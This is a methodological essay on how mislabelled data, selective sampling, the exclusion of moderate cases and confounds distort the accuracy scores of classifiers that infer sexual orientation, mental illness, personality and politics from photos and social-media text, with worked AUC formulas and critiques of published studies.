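Leaving out bisexual people, as both studies tried to do, makes the classes more distinct but narrows the claim. In the British survey, bisexual people made up 40% of the men and 58% of the women who identified as gay, lesbian or bisexual. Gelman and colleagues object to the binary label partly for this reason. They recommend a third category for people the classifier is unsure about, but acknowledge that this would only communicate the uncertainty better and would not turn the label into a scale.

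Which labels are wrong also depends on what is being predicted. Based on figures from Geary and colleagues, about 9% of British women who call themselves heterosexual have felt some attraction to women, and about 4% of heterosexual-identifying men have felt some attraction to men. These people's labels are correct if a paper claims to predict identity, but wrong if it claims to predict whether someone has ever felt same-sex attraction. In the second case, about 9% of the women in the heterosexual class are mislabeled, even though everyone told the truth.

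### Why small classes suffer most

Suppose a register lists 1,000 people, of whom 40 belong to a minority. This 4% share is the one Gelman and colleagues assume for gay US adults in a worked example. The register labels all 40 correctly but also labels 1% of the other 960, about ten people, as members of the minority. Although 99% of its entries are right, 19% of the people it labels as members do not belong to the minority. If the register instead mislabelled 1% of the minority as majority, it would miss fewer than one of the 40 members, and more than 99.9% of the people labelled as majority would still be labelled correctly.

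If *p* is the true share of members and *f* is the share of non-members whom the register wrongly records as members, then

wrong share of the labelled minority = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *p*]

provided that the register misses no true members. With *f* fixed at 1%, the result depends entirely on how rare the class is.

| True share of members | Wrong share of the labelled class |
|---|---|
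| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 4% | 19% |
| 1% | 50% |

Balancing the classes afterwards does not help. If a researcher takes everyone in the labelled minority and an equal number of other people, 19% of the minority labels are still wrong. The error rate of the whole dataset rises from 1% to about 10%, because the researcher has thrown away most of the correct labels.

Leuner noticed that dating-site users "quite frequently" gave their own gender incorrectly, perhaps because they left the default setting unchanged or did not read English well. If a woman looking for men leaves her gender set to "male", the labelling rule classes her as a gay man. The first site he used supplied 292,588 photos of women seeking men and only 11,030 of men seeking men. If 1% of the straight women's photos had been mislabelled this way, they would have made up about 27% of the photos in the gay male class. The same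 error rate among straight men would have accounted for about 12% of the photos in the lesbian class.

Leuner does not report how often the mistake occurred, so the 1% is an assumption. Reviewers also looked at each photo, without seeing the user's stated orientation, and rejected it if the user had obviously entered the wrong gender.

### What random error does to the AUC

If the errors are random, we can calculate exactly how they affect a classifier's AUC. Let *a* be the share of men labelled gay who are heterosexual, and *b* the share of men labelled heterosexual who are gay. The AUC compares pairs of men, one from each class, and when some labels are wrong there are four kinds of pair. The table uses *a* = .10, *b* = .02 and a true AUC of .81.

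| Man labelled gay | Man labelled heterosexual | Chance of drawing this pair | Chance that the first man scores higher | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay | Heterosexual | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = .882 | .81 | .7144 |
| Gay | Gay | (1 − *a*)*b* = .018 | .50 | .0090 |
| Heterosexual | Heterosexual | *a*(1 − *b*) = .098 | .50 | .0490 |
| Heterosexual | Gay | *ab* = .002 | .19 | .0004 |

When both men belong to the same class, the classifier has nothing to distinguish them by, so the chance is one half. When both labels are wrong, the classifier's usual advantage is reversed, so the chance falls from .81 to .19. The contributions add up to .77.

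To get the general formula, write the true AUC as .5 + *d*. Every kind of pair contributes one half times its chance of occurring, and these halves add up to .5. The pairs with two correct labels also add *d*, and the pairs with two wrong labels subtract it. The total is .5 + *d*[(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) − *ab*], and the expression in square brackets simplifies to 1 − *a* − *b*. Therefore

AUC observed = .5 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(AUC true − .5)

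Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove this relation in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, and Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) derive an equivalent one in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*. When *a* + *b* is less than 1, random error moves every AUC towards .50 by the same proportion, so the better of two classifiers still scores higher, as it does with accuracy.

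The formula takes the classifier as given, but wrong labels in the training data can also make the classifier worse. Menon and colleagues give an upper limit on how far a trained model's ranking can fall short of the best possible one, and this limit grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *a* − *b*). Charoenphakdee and colleagues add that the effect of wrong labels can depend on how the model penalises mistakes. With some penalties, including the logistic one that Wang and Kosinski used, the weights that best fit the faulty labels may differ from those that best fit the correct labels. A flexible enough model with enough data would avoid this problem, but a regression with 500 weights might not.

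Kosinski and Wang replied to their critics that correcting any wrong labels would raise their model's accuracy. This is right if the errors are random. If *a* were .10 and *b* were .02, the published AUC of .81 for men would correspond to a true AUC of .85, and the .71 for women to .74. Retraining on the corrected labels might raise the scores further. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for their dataset, so these values only illustrate the size of the effect.

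The calculation assumes that mislabelled people are typical of their true class. Menon and colleagues assume this from the start by treating each labelled class as a mixture of random draws from the two true classes. The assumption would hold for a clerk's typing errors, but it might not hold for people whose identity and attraction differ. For example, a woman who is mostly attracted to men and has once been attracted to a woman may not photograph herself, or write, like a typical lesbian. The assumption also need not hold for people who do not disclose their orientation.

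### When wrong labels raise the score

The gender field shows how error can work in a classifier's favour. Suppose a dataset has 700 gay men, and 100 straight women join them because the site recorded them as men seeking men. The comparison class consists of correctly labelled straight men. A program that detects only whether a face looks female, and cannot distinguish gay men from straight men at all, ranks each of the women above every straight man. It ranks the gay men higher half the time. Its AUC is

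(100 × 1 + 700 × .5) / 800 = .56

The program knows nothing about sexual orientation, so the correct figure is .50. Random error could never have produced the extra .06.

Label errors can also raise the AUC of a classifier that has some ability. Suppose 12.5% of the gay class are actually women, and a model has an AUC of .81 on the real gay men but ranks all the women above the straight men. Its observed AUC is then .83. Someone who knew the error rate and applied the formula for random error would adjust the .83 to .88, which is further from the true .81.

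Both dating-site studies screened for this error in their manual checks, so the example illustrates a risk and does not explain their results. It does show that Kosinski and Wang's reply needs a condition, because correcting errors raises the score only when the errors are unrelated to the model's input.

Label errors that depend on people's features are not always harmful. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove that for a broad class of such errors, a method that learns the best ranking for the faulty labels also learns the best ranking for the true ones, given enough data. This seems plausible when most of the mislabelled people are borderline cases, because label errors in the middle of a ranking need not change its order. But the theorem is about what a model can learn, so it doesn't make the score against faulty labels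 correct. It also doesn't help with the 100 women, who belong in neither class of men.

Researchers usually cannot estimate label error rates from the labelled data alone, because a weak classifier with good labels and a strong classifier with bad labels can produce the same scores. They need to survey a random sample from each labelled class, using a question that names the quantity being studied. Each class needs its own sample because one overall error rate would hide a high error rate in a small class. If 20 of 200 people labelled gay were mislabelled, the estimate of *a* would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%.

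The same sample can show whether the errors are random. If they are, heterosexual men mislabeled as gay should get about the same scores from the classifier as other heterosexual men. If their scores are much higher, the model has learned something about how people get mislabeled. Researchers generally can't run these checks on photos collected from public profiles. Mental health is one of the few areas where a team has compared labels taken from social media with an independent assessment.

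### Three substitutes for a diagnosis

Most researchers who try to detect mental illness from social media posts lack access to medical records, so they look for a public behaviour to use in place of a diagnosis. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested three such substitutes for a schizophrenia diagnosis, each based on a method from earlier research.

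For the most indirect substitute, affiliation, Ernala and colleagues labelled 861 Twitter users as having schizophrenia because they followed the account of a schizophrenia support organisation. For the second, they searched for users who had publicly stated that they had a diagnosis, removed irrelevant matches by hand, and kept 412. They call these statements self-reports, although the users were writing for their followers, not answering a researcher's question. For the third, two psychiatrists read the statements of 635 users, along with up to 20 surrounding posts, and judged 153 of them to be genuine.

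The team matched each group with Twitter users who had not mentioned schizophrenia and had similar numbers of posts, followers and accounts followed. It then trained a separate classifier on each substitute. The features were the 500 most frequent words and short phrases, plus 50 measures of emotion, thought and style from a standard psychological dictionary.

For comparison, Ernala and colleagues recruited 88 patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia and 55 healthy people whom clinicians had screened for psychiatric disorders. The participants agreed to share their Facebook or Twitter archives. The team trained a fourth classifier on data from 80% of the participants and tested all four classifiers on data from the remaining 20 patients and nine healthy people.

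| Label used for training | People with the label | Controls | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the 29 held-out participants | Accuracy on the 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the support account | 861 | 539 | .95 | .20 | 21% |
| States a diagnosis | 412 | 345 | .80 | .38 | 48% |
| Statement judged genuine by psychiatrists | 153 | 107 | .85 | .51 | 55% |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 | 46 | .76 | .82 | 76% |

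The model that scored best in cross-validation was the worst at recognising patients. It identified two of the 20 and wrongly flagged five of the nine healthy people. None of the three models trained on Twitter labels did better than calling everyone a patient, which would have been right for 20 of the 29 people, or 69%.

An AUC of .20 is well below chance, which means that the affiliation model tended to rank healthy people above patients. The words it relied on suggest that it had learned to recognise people who talk about mental illness. "Mental health", "help", "illness" and "stigma" all counted towards schizophrenia, while swearing counted against it. The followers of a support organisation include carers, clinicians and campaigners, who may well use the mental health terms more than patients do. The model misclassified one healthy participant for having written about mental health and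 missed a patient who swore a lot.

All three models scored much lower on people with verified diagnoses than in cross-validation. If random mistakes had been the only fault in the Twitter labels, the models should have scored higher on the verified group, so these results do not fit the formula for random error.

The source and amount of text changed along with the labels. The three models were trained on Twitter posts, but 99% of the participants' posts came from Facebook. Each patient supplied over 100,000 posts on average, compared with about 1,650 for each follower of the support account. Ernala and colleagues tried to show that the two sites were comparable by measuring how similar the participants' language was on each. On a scale where 1 means identical, they found .98 for patients and .84 for healthy people. This is weak reassurance, because the followers' language scored .91 for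 similarity to the patients' language on the same kind of measure, and the model trained on those followers failed completely.

The test group was also tiny, with 20 patients and nine healthy people. By a standard approximation, an AUC of .51 from a group that size has a margin of error of about ±.23, so the apparent gain from the psychiatrists' judgement could be chance. The gap between .20 and .82 is much too large to be chance, but the fourth model had an easier task because its training and test participants came from the same clinics and the same recruitment.

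Comparing the three substitutes is more informative, because all of them came from Twitter and were evaluated on the same test. Performance on patients improved as the evidence for each person's diagnosis got stronger, even though the number of training examples fell from 1,400 to 260. Given the margin of error, this pattern is suggestive but doesn't establish a firm ranking. The safest conclusion is that the .95 accurately measured how well the model could find followers of a support account but provided almost no evidence about whether it could find patients.

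### Personality types and tags on Reddit

Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums, offers labels that seem more direct. Many forums let users display a short tag, called a flair, next to their name. A flair is a profile-derived label because users choose it to tell other members something about themselves.

Gjurković (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media*, used Reddit to build two datasets for predicting personality from text. MBTI9k covers more than 13,000 users and is based on the types they declared for themselves under the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types using four two-way choices, such as introvert or extravert. PANDORA adds scores for the Big Five, the five personality scales that academic psychologists generally prefer. Gjurković collected these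 scores from posts in which users shared their own test results.

A user's declared Myers-Briggs type can be wrong because they took a poor online version of the test, remembered an old result, or picked the type whose description they liked best. The test also divides each trait into two categories, so somebody who scores just on the introverted side of the line gets the same label as an extreme introvert, and could easily get the opposite label on another day. Gjurković acknowledges that many academic psychologists do not accept the Myers-Briggs model because they doubt that it measures personality properly.

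The classifiers nevertheless predicted Myers-Briggs types well, with F1 scores of 75% to 82% on each of the four choices and the complete type correct for 42% of users. For the Big Five, the correlations between predicted and reported scores were only about .2 to .4. F1 scores and correlations are not on the same scale, so these figures don't show that text reveals Myers-Briggs types better than it reveals the Big Five traits, which psychologists trust more. The type labels may also be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to personality, for example if people who identify strongly with a type adopt the way its fans write.

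Gjurković tested whether the declared types carry any information about personality. He trained classifiers on users who had given only a Myers-Briggs type, then used a smaller group with both Myers-Briggs and Big Five labels to convert the classifiers' outputs into Big Five scores. The converted scores agreed with the Big Five scores of a separate group of users well enough for him to conclude that the types have something in common with the better-established traits. Anyone with two measures for some of the same people can run this check, but it cannot rule out errors that both measures share. Here, both measures came from what Reddit users chose to post about themselves.

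For simpler attributes, it is often unclear what the tag means. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, collected flairs showing gender, age and native language to test whether programs that identify a text's author make more mistakes about some groups than others. Their gender dataset has 2,842 users labelled "man", 2,991 labelled "woman" and 1,149 labelled "trans\*". They call the label a proxy because nobody can know whether a user meant the flair to describe their sex or their gender, especially as each forum has its own conventions. A trans woman might choose a flair that reads as "woman" on one forum and "trans" on another.

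Wyss and Overdorf's label for age was stricter than Ernala and colleagues' affiliation label for illness. They used flairs that gave a year of birth, rather than assuming that everyone who posted in a forum for a particular generation belonged to it. They compared people born from 1968 to 1972 with people born from 1999 to 2003. Because the gap is wide, a user whose flair is off by a few years is unlikely to be put in the wrong group. However, a good score would show only that a program can distinguish people in their early fifties from people in their early twenties, which is much easier than estimating an age.

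Wyss and Overdorf also removed anyone whose flairs fitted more than one gender category, to avoid giving people a label they would not use for themselves. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the results apply only to people whose flairs fit a single category.

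## Checking who is in the dataset and who is missing

Discarding people with unclear labels is one of several things that can make a dataset differ from the population a claim is about. To be included, a person must have the attribute, disclose it, use the site that supplies the data, post enough usable material and pass the researchers' filters. People in the comparison class go through similar steps. Each step can raise or lower a classifier's score, as in these invented examples for a program that recognises smokers from photos.

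| Step | Could raise the score | Could lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Having the attribute | Most smokers in the dataset smoke heavily, and their skin and teeth show it | Many of them smoke only at parties |
| Disclosing it | Smokers who admit it also pose with cigarettes | Smokers who deny it end up among the non-smokers |
| Using the site | The site attracts smokers from one music scene, who dress alike | Everyone on the site dresses alike, smokers or not |
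| Posting usable material | Only people with many photos qualify, so the model has more to go on | Smokers with the most obvious signs avoid close-ups |
| Surviving the filters | Researchers discard blurred photos | Researchers discard photos with cigarettes in them |

A filtering step that removes people at random only makes the dataset smaller. The AUC changes when a person's chance of staying in the dataset depends on how easy they are to recognise, and small differences add up over several steps. Suppose half of all smokers are easy to recognise, with an AUC of .90 against non-smokers, and the other half are hard to recognise, with an AUC of .60. The AUC for all smokers is the average, .75, because both halves are compared with the same non-smokers.

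Now suppose that 60% of the easy group and 50% of the hard group get through each of the last four steps. About 13% of the easy group and 6% of the hard group reach the dataset, so the easy group makes up two-thirds of the smokers in it. The AUC rises from .75 to .80. The researcher cannot recover the original AUC because the dataset has no scores for the missing people.

### Open users and private ones

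Everyone labelled gay in Wang and Kosinski's dataset had told other users of a dating site that they were looking for same-sex partners. Gelman and colleagues stress that these people wanted others to know their orientation. They add that nobody has a representative sample of photos of gay or straight people, so every study of this kind has to extrapolate. Wang and Kosinski's test on Facebook photos did not avoid this problem, because the gay men in it had liked at least two pages with names such as "I love being gay".

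Wang and Kosinski acknowledge in the 2018 paper that people with more recognisable faces may be more likely to come out. If so, the dataset contains too many easy cases. They reply that people who are open about their orientation still need privacy. That is a fair point about harm, since a man can be open on a dating site and say nothing at work, and a classifier that recognises only men like him could still expose him to his employer. But in making this reply, they concede that the measured accuracy may apply only to people who are already open somewhere.

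How many people this leaves out depends on the country. Pachankis and Bränström (2019), in *How many sexual minorities are hidden?*, estimate that 83.0% of lesbian, gay and bisexual adults worldwide conceal their orientation from all or most people. They started from the EU's 2012 online survey of 85,582 people in 28 countries. Respondents said how many of their family, friends, neighbours, colleagues and medical staff they were open with. Anyone who answered "none" or "a few" for all five groups counted as concealing.

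Pachankis and Bränström projected rates for the rest of the world by fitting a straight line between the share of people who conceal their orientation in each European country and an index of that country's laws, which runs from −12 (most protective) to 8 (most hostile). The line explains 53% of the variation between the European countries. Extended to the most hostile score, it gives 124%, so they capped the projections at 100%. The highest projections are therefore the least reliable. In the survey, about a third of respondents in Northern and Western Europe concealed their orientation, compared with about four-fifths in Eastern Europe. The projection for Northern and Western Europe is 36.5%, which is probably a better guide to a US dating site than the global figure of 83.0%.

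Neither figure measures who is missing from dating sites. The five groups do not include partners, so a man who hides his orientation from everyone he knows could still have a profile. The survey also recruited through LGBT websites and social media, so its respondents were probably more open than average, which would make its estimates of concealment too low.

Suppose that the AUC of .81 for men holds only for those who are open about being gay, and that everyone who conceals it is missing from the dataset. The AUC for all gay men is then the average of .81 and the unknown AUC for the missing men, weighted by the size of each group.

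| AUC for men who conceal | AUC for all gay men if 36.5% conceal | AUC for all gay men if 83% conceal |
|---|---|---|
| .81 | .81 | .81 |
| .65 | .75 | .68 |
| .50 | .70 | .55 |

In a country like those in Western Europe, the classifier would still have an AUC of .70 even if it only guessed at random for men who conceal that they are gay. Non-disclosure alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result there. It could explain nearly all of the result in places where most gay people hide, which are also the places where exposure is most dangerous. The AUC for the missing men could even be below .50 if they take care to look conventional.

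### The men with five photos

The AUC of .91 for men was computed from the 219 gay and 327 straight men who had five usable photos, about one in fourteen of the men in the full sample. A group this size gives a margin of error of about ±.03, by a standard approximation. It is harder to know whether these men resemble the others. Straight men were about one and a half times as likely as gay men to have five usable photos, so at least one of the steps affected the two classes differently.

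Part of the rise in AUC from .81 to .91 may therefore come from who these men are rather than from averaging over more photos. Men who post five clear portraits may take more care over how they look, or use the site more seriously. Scoring the same 546 men on one photo each would separate the two effects. If their AUC were .81, the extra photos would account for the whole gain, and if it were .86, for only half.

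Assuming scores follow a bell curve in each class, averaging alone would produce the whole rise only if about 70% of the variation within a class came from differences between photos of the same man. That seems high for a network designed to give similar output for every photo of one person, though the classifier's scores may vary more than the network's output. Anyone with several photos per user could measure this percentage.

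Studying only white users removed a possible confound, because a model could have scored well by detecting ethnicity if the gay and straight users on the site had different ethnic mixes. It also left no evidence about anyone else. Kosinski and Wang expect similar results for other ethnicities, arguing that similar biological, developmental and cultural factors affect everyone, but their data cannot test this prediction.

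### Politicians, partisans and quieter users

Researchers have directly tested the effect of selection on political classifiers. By 2012, several papers had reported that programs could tell Republicans from Democrats on Twitter with more than 90% accuracy. One of them, co-written by Derek Ruths, reported 93%. The users in these tests were mostly politicians, people listed in party directories and people who stated their politics in their profiles. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) tested the same methods on people who were less vocal about politics.

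The study used three groups of Twitter users. The first consisted of US governors, senators and representatives. To find the second group, the "politically active", the researchers searched profiles for words such as "Republican" and "liberal", then read each profile to exclude people who were only insulting the other side. The third group, the "politically modest", had nothing partisan in their profiles but had tweeted enough about politics for a stranger to judge their side.

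To build the third group, Cohen and Ruths began with 10,000 US users and selected up to ten political tweets from each. They found the tweets using hashtags that politicians of both parties used about equally, because searching for partisan hashtags would have favoured users who were easy to classify. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged each of 1,500 users, and a user stayed in the dataset if at least three workers named the same party.

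The classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. Its features, taken from each user's latest 1,000 tweets, included the words, hashtags and account names that most distinguished the parties. Cohen and Ruths trained and tested it separately on each group, using ten-fold cross-validation. The last column below gives the accuracy of always guessing the larger party.

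| Group | Republicans | Democrats | Classifier's accuracy | Always guessing the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 203 | 194 | 91% | 51% |
| Politically active | 860 | 977 | 84% | 53% |
| Politically modest | 105 | 157 | 68% | 60% |

The classifier beat the simple guess by 40 percentage points for politicians but by only 8 for modest users. Its 68% accuracy on the 262 modest users has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the remaining advantage is slight. Classifiers trained on one group did worse on the other groups, with accuracies from 54% to 72%.

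Cohen and Ruths report some figures inconsistently. They give the accuracy for modest users as "barely 65%" in the abstract, and the size of the group as 327 in the text. They also write in the introduction that a classifier trained on politicians got only 11% of modest users right, but their results show 66%. The three groups rank in the same order whichever figures are correct.

Differences in how the parties talked are a better explanation for the decline than a shortage of training examples. Strongly partisan hashtags appeared in 44% of politicians' tweets, 32% of active users' and 24% of modest users'. The overlap between the topics that Republicans and Democrats discussed was 37% among politicians, 48% among active users and 61% among modest users. A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the cause, because the classifier did best on the politicians, who were also few.

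The source of the labels also differed between groups, though. Politicians have a known party and active users had named their own, while the modest users' labels were strangers' guesses. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, object that such guesses may be wrong or biased. If the errors were random, almost a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong for an accuracy of 84% to look like 68%. That is a high error rate, but agreement among three of five strangers who have read ten tweets is weak evidence of how somebody votes, so mislabelling may well account for part of the drop.

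On the other hand, the modest users were still more political than most. Only about 3% of the original 10,000 were included, and the rest had said too little for anyone to label them. Accuracy on a random sample of Twitter users could easily be below 68%. *From which world is your graph?* (2017) compared several methods on 752 labelled users and also found that most existing methods scored below 80% on average users.

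### Have newer models solved the problem?

Large language models can guess a person's politics without training on labelled users, but researchers still need labelled users to test them. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on data from two websites. From Debate.org, they used the 3,511 debaters who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, which is 8% of the 42,906 debaters in the full dataset.

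Reddit has no field for party. Lee and colleagues took 1,000 users from a conservative forum and 1,000 from a Democratic one, after excluding anyone whose comments there had a negative average score from other members. They then gave the model those users' comments from other forums. These are its F1 scores, with .50 expected from guessing:

| Source of the texts | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
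| Non-political topics | .685 | .799 |
| Politics | .750 | .829 |

The result for non-political topics is impressive, but it comes from people who also write about politics elsewhere. On Debate.org, the model did better on topics where more of the participants also joined political debates, with a correlation of .63. Those topics also tended to be closer to politics, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of who was writing. Reddit users may have been easier to classify because approval from fellow partisans selects for typical partisans, or because they supplied about 23 texts each, compared with six on Debate.org.

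To validate the Reddit labels, Lee and colleagues had five people guess each user's political side from a sample of comments, and the majority guess matched the label 92% of the time. This supports the labels, but it also confirms that strangers can easily infer the selected users' politics. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that both samples favour people who are willing to show their politics, and that the results may not apply to a broader population. Unlike Cohen and Ruths, they did not test a group that was less vocal about politics.

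Selecting active users can have a similar effect even when nobody selects for politics. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) studied people who rate the notes that users attach to posts on X, formerly Twitter. It divided these raters into ten groups by number of ratings, and the most active tended to be the most polarised. Researchers often require a minimum number of posts or ratings so that the model has enough material, and this may remove moderates from the dataset.

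A better way to reach ordinary users is to recruit people for a survey and ask for their account names. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) reused a 2018 survey whose participants had reported their own politics. Of 1,901 valid accounts, 1,384 were still available under the same name. The researchers gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only the account names and let them search the web.

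Politics was the hardest to predict of the four attributes Alizadeh and colleagues tested, which also included gender, age and social class. Choosing between liberal, moderate and conservative, GPT-4o classified more than half of the users correctly and o3 less than half. Alizadeh and colleagues consider anything above 50% well above chance, but they had merged "somewhat liberal" and "somewhat conservative" into the moderate class, which may have made it by far the largest. If it held 60% of the users, labeling everyone moderate would have been more accurate than o3.

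These results cannot be compared directly with those of Lee and colleagues, who used two classes and supplied the texts themselves. No study here tests one current model on the same task with both partisans and a surveyed sample, so it is unclear how much of the gap Cohen and Ruths found has closed.

### Dropping the middle

Merging moderates into one class makes a task harder, but researchers more often leave them out, which makes it easier. In *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints*, Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues (2022) collected the political labels that about 91,000 Reddit users displayed in a forum for political jokes. They report accuracies of up to 90.63% for economic views, and they removed centrists for their two-class models.

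A dataset that leaves out political moderates can overstate how closely word use is related to ideology. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues asked 3,938 US Twitter users to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. Conservatives more often used a group of words that included "god", "pray" and "blessed". The correlation between using these words and being conservative was .249 when the researchers compared only the two extremes, but less than half that, .108, when they compared moderate conservatives with moderate liberals.

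To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a program's scores have a correlation of .3 with how conservative people are, and both follow a bell curve. If we split the population at the midpoint of conservatism, the upper half is on average .80 standard deviations more conservative than the mean. Its scores are on average .3 × .80 = .24 standard deviations above the mean, and the lower half's are .24 below, a gap of .48 standard deviations.

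Scores also vary within each half, with a standard deviation of about .97. For two bell curves with the same spread,

AUC = Φ(gap / (√2 × spread))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Here the number in brackets is .35, and the AUC is .64.

Suppose the dataset includes only the most conservative tenth and the least conservative tenth. These groups average about 1.75 standard deviations from the mean in conservatism, so their average scores are .53 above and .53 below the mean score. The gap between their average scores more than doubles, to 1.05, while the spread within each group hardly changes, at .96, which gives an AUC of .78.

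| People compared | Share of the population included | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower halves | 100% | .64 |
| Top and bottom thirds | 67% | .68 |
| Top and bottom quarters | 50% | .71 |
| Top and bottom tenths | 20% | .78 |
| The middle 80%, split at the midpoint | 80% | .60 |

The program and its scores are the same in every row. Someone who read only that it "distinguishes conservatives from liberals with an AUC of .78" would not know that its AUC is .60 for the four-fifths of people the researchers left out. A paper that compares extreme groups should therefore report how many people fell between them and the AUC with those people included.

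Leaving out bisexual people can have the same effect if their scores tend to fall between those of the other two groups. Kosinski and Wang are right that the omission does not invalidate their finding about gay and straight people, but the AUC could be lower if bisexual people were included. If it were .71 for lesbians and, say, .60 for bisexual women, it would be about .65 for the two groups together, assuming that bisexual women made up 58% of them, as in the British survey.

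## Finding what else separates the classes

A confound can make a classifier's score misleading even when the labels are correct and the dataset contains the right people. For example, gay and straight users of dating sites might differ in how they dress, who takes their pictures or which site they joined. To look for such confounds, a researcher first lists everything that could differ between the classes, then tries to predict the label from each item alone. Finally, the researcher removes each item, or balances it so that it is equally common in both classes, and scores the classifier again.

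### Predicting from a cue, and taking it away

For a yes/no difference, the prediction takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose 60% of one class wear glasses in their photos and 40% of the other class do. Take one person from each class, guess that the one with glasses belongs to the first class, and toss a coin if both or neither have them. The guess is right for 36% of pairs, wrong for 16% and a coin toss for 48%, so the AUC is .60. In general, if a share *p* of one class and a smaller share *q* of the other have the feature,

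AUC = .5 + (*p* − *q*)/2

Removing a cue is harder to interpret, because a cue that predicts well alone may make little difference when it is gone. For any AUC, let *z* be the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. An AUC of .50 gives a *z* of 0, and .84 gives a *z* of about 1. If a cue is unrelated to the classifier's other information within each class, and the scores follow bell curves, then

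*z*²(everything) = *z*²(the cue) + *z*²(the rest)

The values combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding a small value to a large one raises the total only slightly. The table shows this for a classifier with an AUC of .81, the single-photo figure for men in Wang and Kosinski's study.

| AUC from the cue alone | AUC after removing the cue |
|---|---|
| .55 | .81 |
| .60 | .80 |
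| .65 | .78 |
| .70 | .76 |
| .75 | .71 |
| .80 | .60 |

Removing a cue that gives an AUC of .60 on its own can lower the classifier's AUC by only .01, even if the classifier had used the cue fully. The fall can be smaller still if cues overlap. If straight women wear both eyeshadow and lipstick more often than lesbians, a model that can no longer use eyeshadow can get much of the same information from lipstick. Small falls from removing cues one at a time therefore don't show that the cues contribute little together.

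### Seven questions and no photographs

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell tried to predict sexual orientation from habits of presentation alone. They chose which habits to test by looking at Wang and Kosinski's composite faces, each an average of many photos. The composite straight woman appears to wear eyeshadow, unlike the composite lesbian, and the composite gay man has visible glasses. They then surveyed 8,000 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, asking 77 yes/no questions about such habits, along with questions about gender and orientation.

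Eyeshadow alone identified the lesbian in 63% of pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman. By the formula above, the shares of lesbian and straight women who wore eyeshadow differed by about 26 percentage points. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then added six questions: whether the woman ever used make-up, had long hair, had short hair, wore coloured lipstick, liked how she looked in glasses, and worked outdoors. A linear classifier using all seven answers was right for 70% of pairs. They trained it on 70% of the respondents, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 500 times. The results varied by about 3 points.

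Wang and Kosinski's model had almost the same AUC, .71, for women with one photo each. If their photos showed the seven answers as clearly as the survey did, and the model used all of them, the triangle rule would leave an AUC of only about .57 for everything else in the face. These assumptions give an upper estimate of what presentation could explain through these questions, since no photo shows whether a woman works outdoors. But photos also show many aspects of presentation that the seven questions leave out.

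A real difference between two groups can be nearly useless for telling their members apart. The survey also included height for comparison, and about 10% of lesbians were over 5 feet 9 inches tall, compared with 5% of straight women. But guessing that the taller of two women was the lesbian worked only 51% of the time, because most lesbians are not unusually tall.

These results show that presentation could produce an AUC like the one for women, but not that it did, because Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had no access to the model or the dating-site users. They also give no comparable figure for men, for whom the photo classifier did much better. The differences they list for men, including beards, glasses and tans, are promising, but the list doesn't show whether those answers would yield an AUC of .60 or .80.

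### Jaws, hormones and camera angles

Wang and Kosinski accept that their classifier used grooming as well as fixed features such as the shape of the nose. To test fixed features separately, they trained a second model on the positions of points that Face++ marks around the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and edge of the face. These positions do not directly record make-up or skin tone. With five photos per person, the second model had an AUC of .85 for men and .70 for women. The outline of the face alone gave .75 for men and .63 for women, and Wang and Kosinski argue that grooming cannot easily change this outline.

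They connect these results to prenatal hormone theory, which attributes same-sex attraction to too little exposure to androgens (hormones such as testosterone) before birth in gay men and too much in lesbians. If the theory is right, gay men's faces should be more feminine than other men's, and lesbians' faces more masculine than other women's. Their composite faces fit this pattern. The gay man's has a narrower jaw, a longer nose and a larger forehead than the straight man's, while the lesbian's has a wider jaw, a shorter nose and a smaller forehead than the straight woman's.

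The size of the effect gives the theory less support. A facial femininity score alone had an AUC of only .57 for men. By the triangle rule, removing a cue that weak from a classifier with an AUC of .81 would lower the AUC by less than .01. The groups may really differ in facial femininity, but almost all of the classifier's success must come from something else. Even the .57 may not reflect bone structure, since a beard or a smile can change how feminine a face looks.

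Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that camera angle could explain the outlines instead. A photo taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller, and one taken from above does the reverse. If straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women tend to hold it high, the composites would differ as Wang and Kosinski describe, even if the faces were identical. The nostrils are also more visible in the composites of the straight man and the lesbian, which is consistent with photos taken from below.

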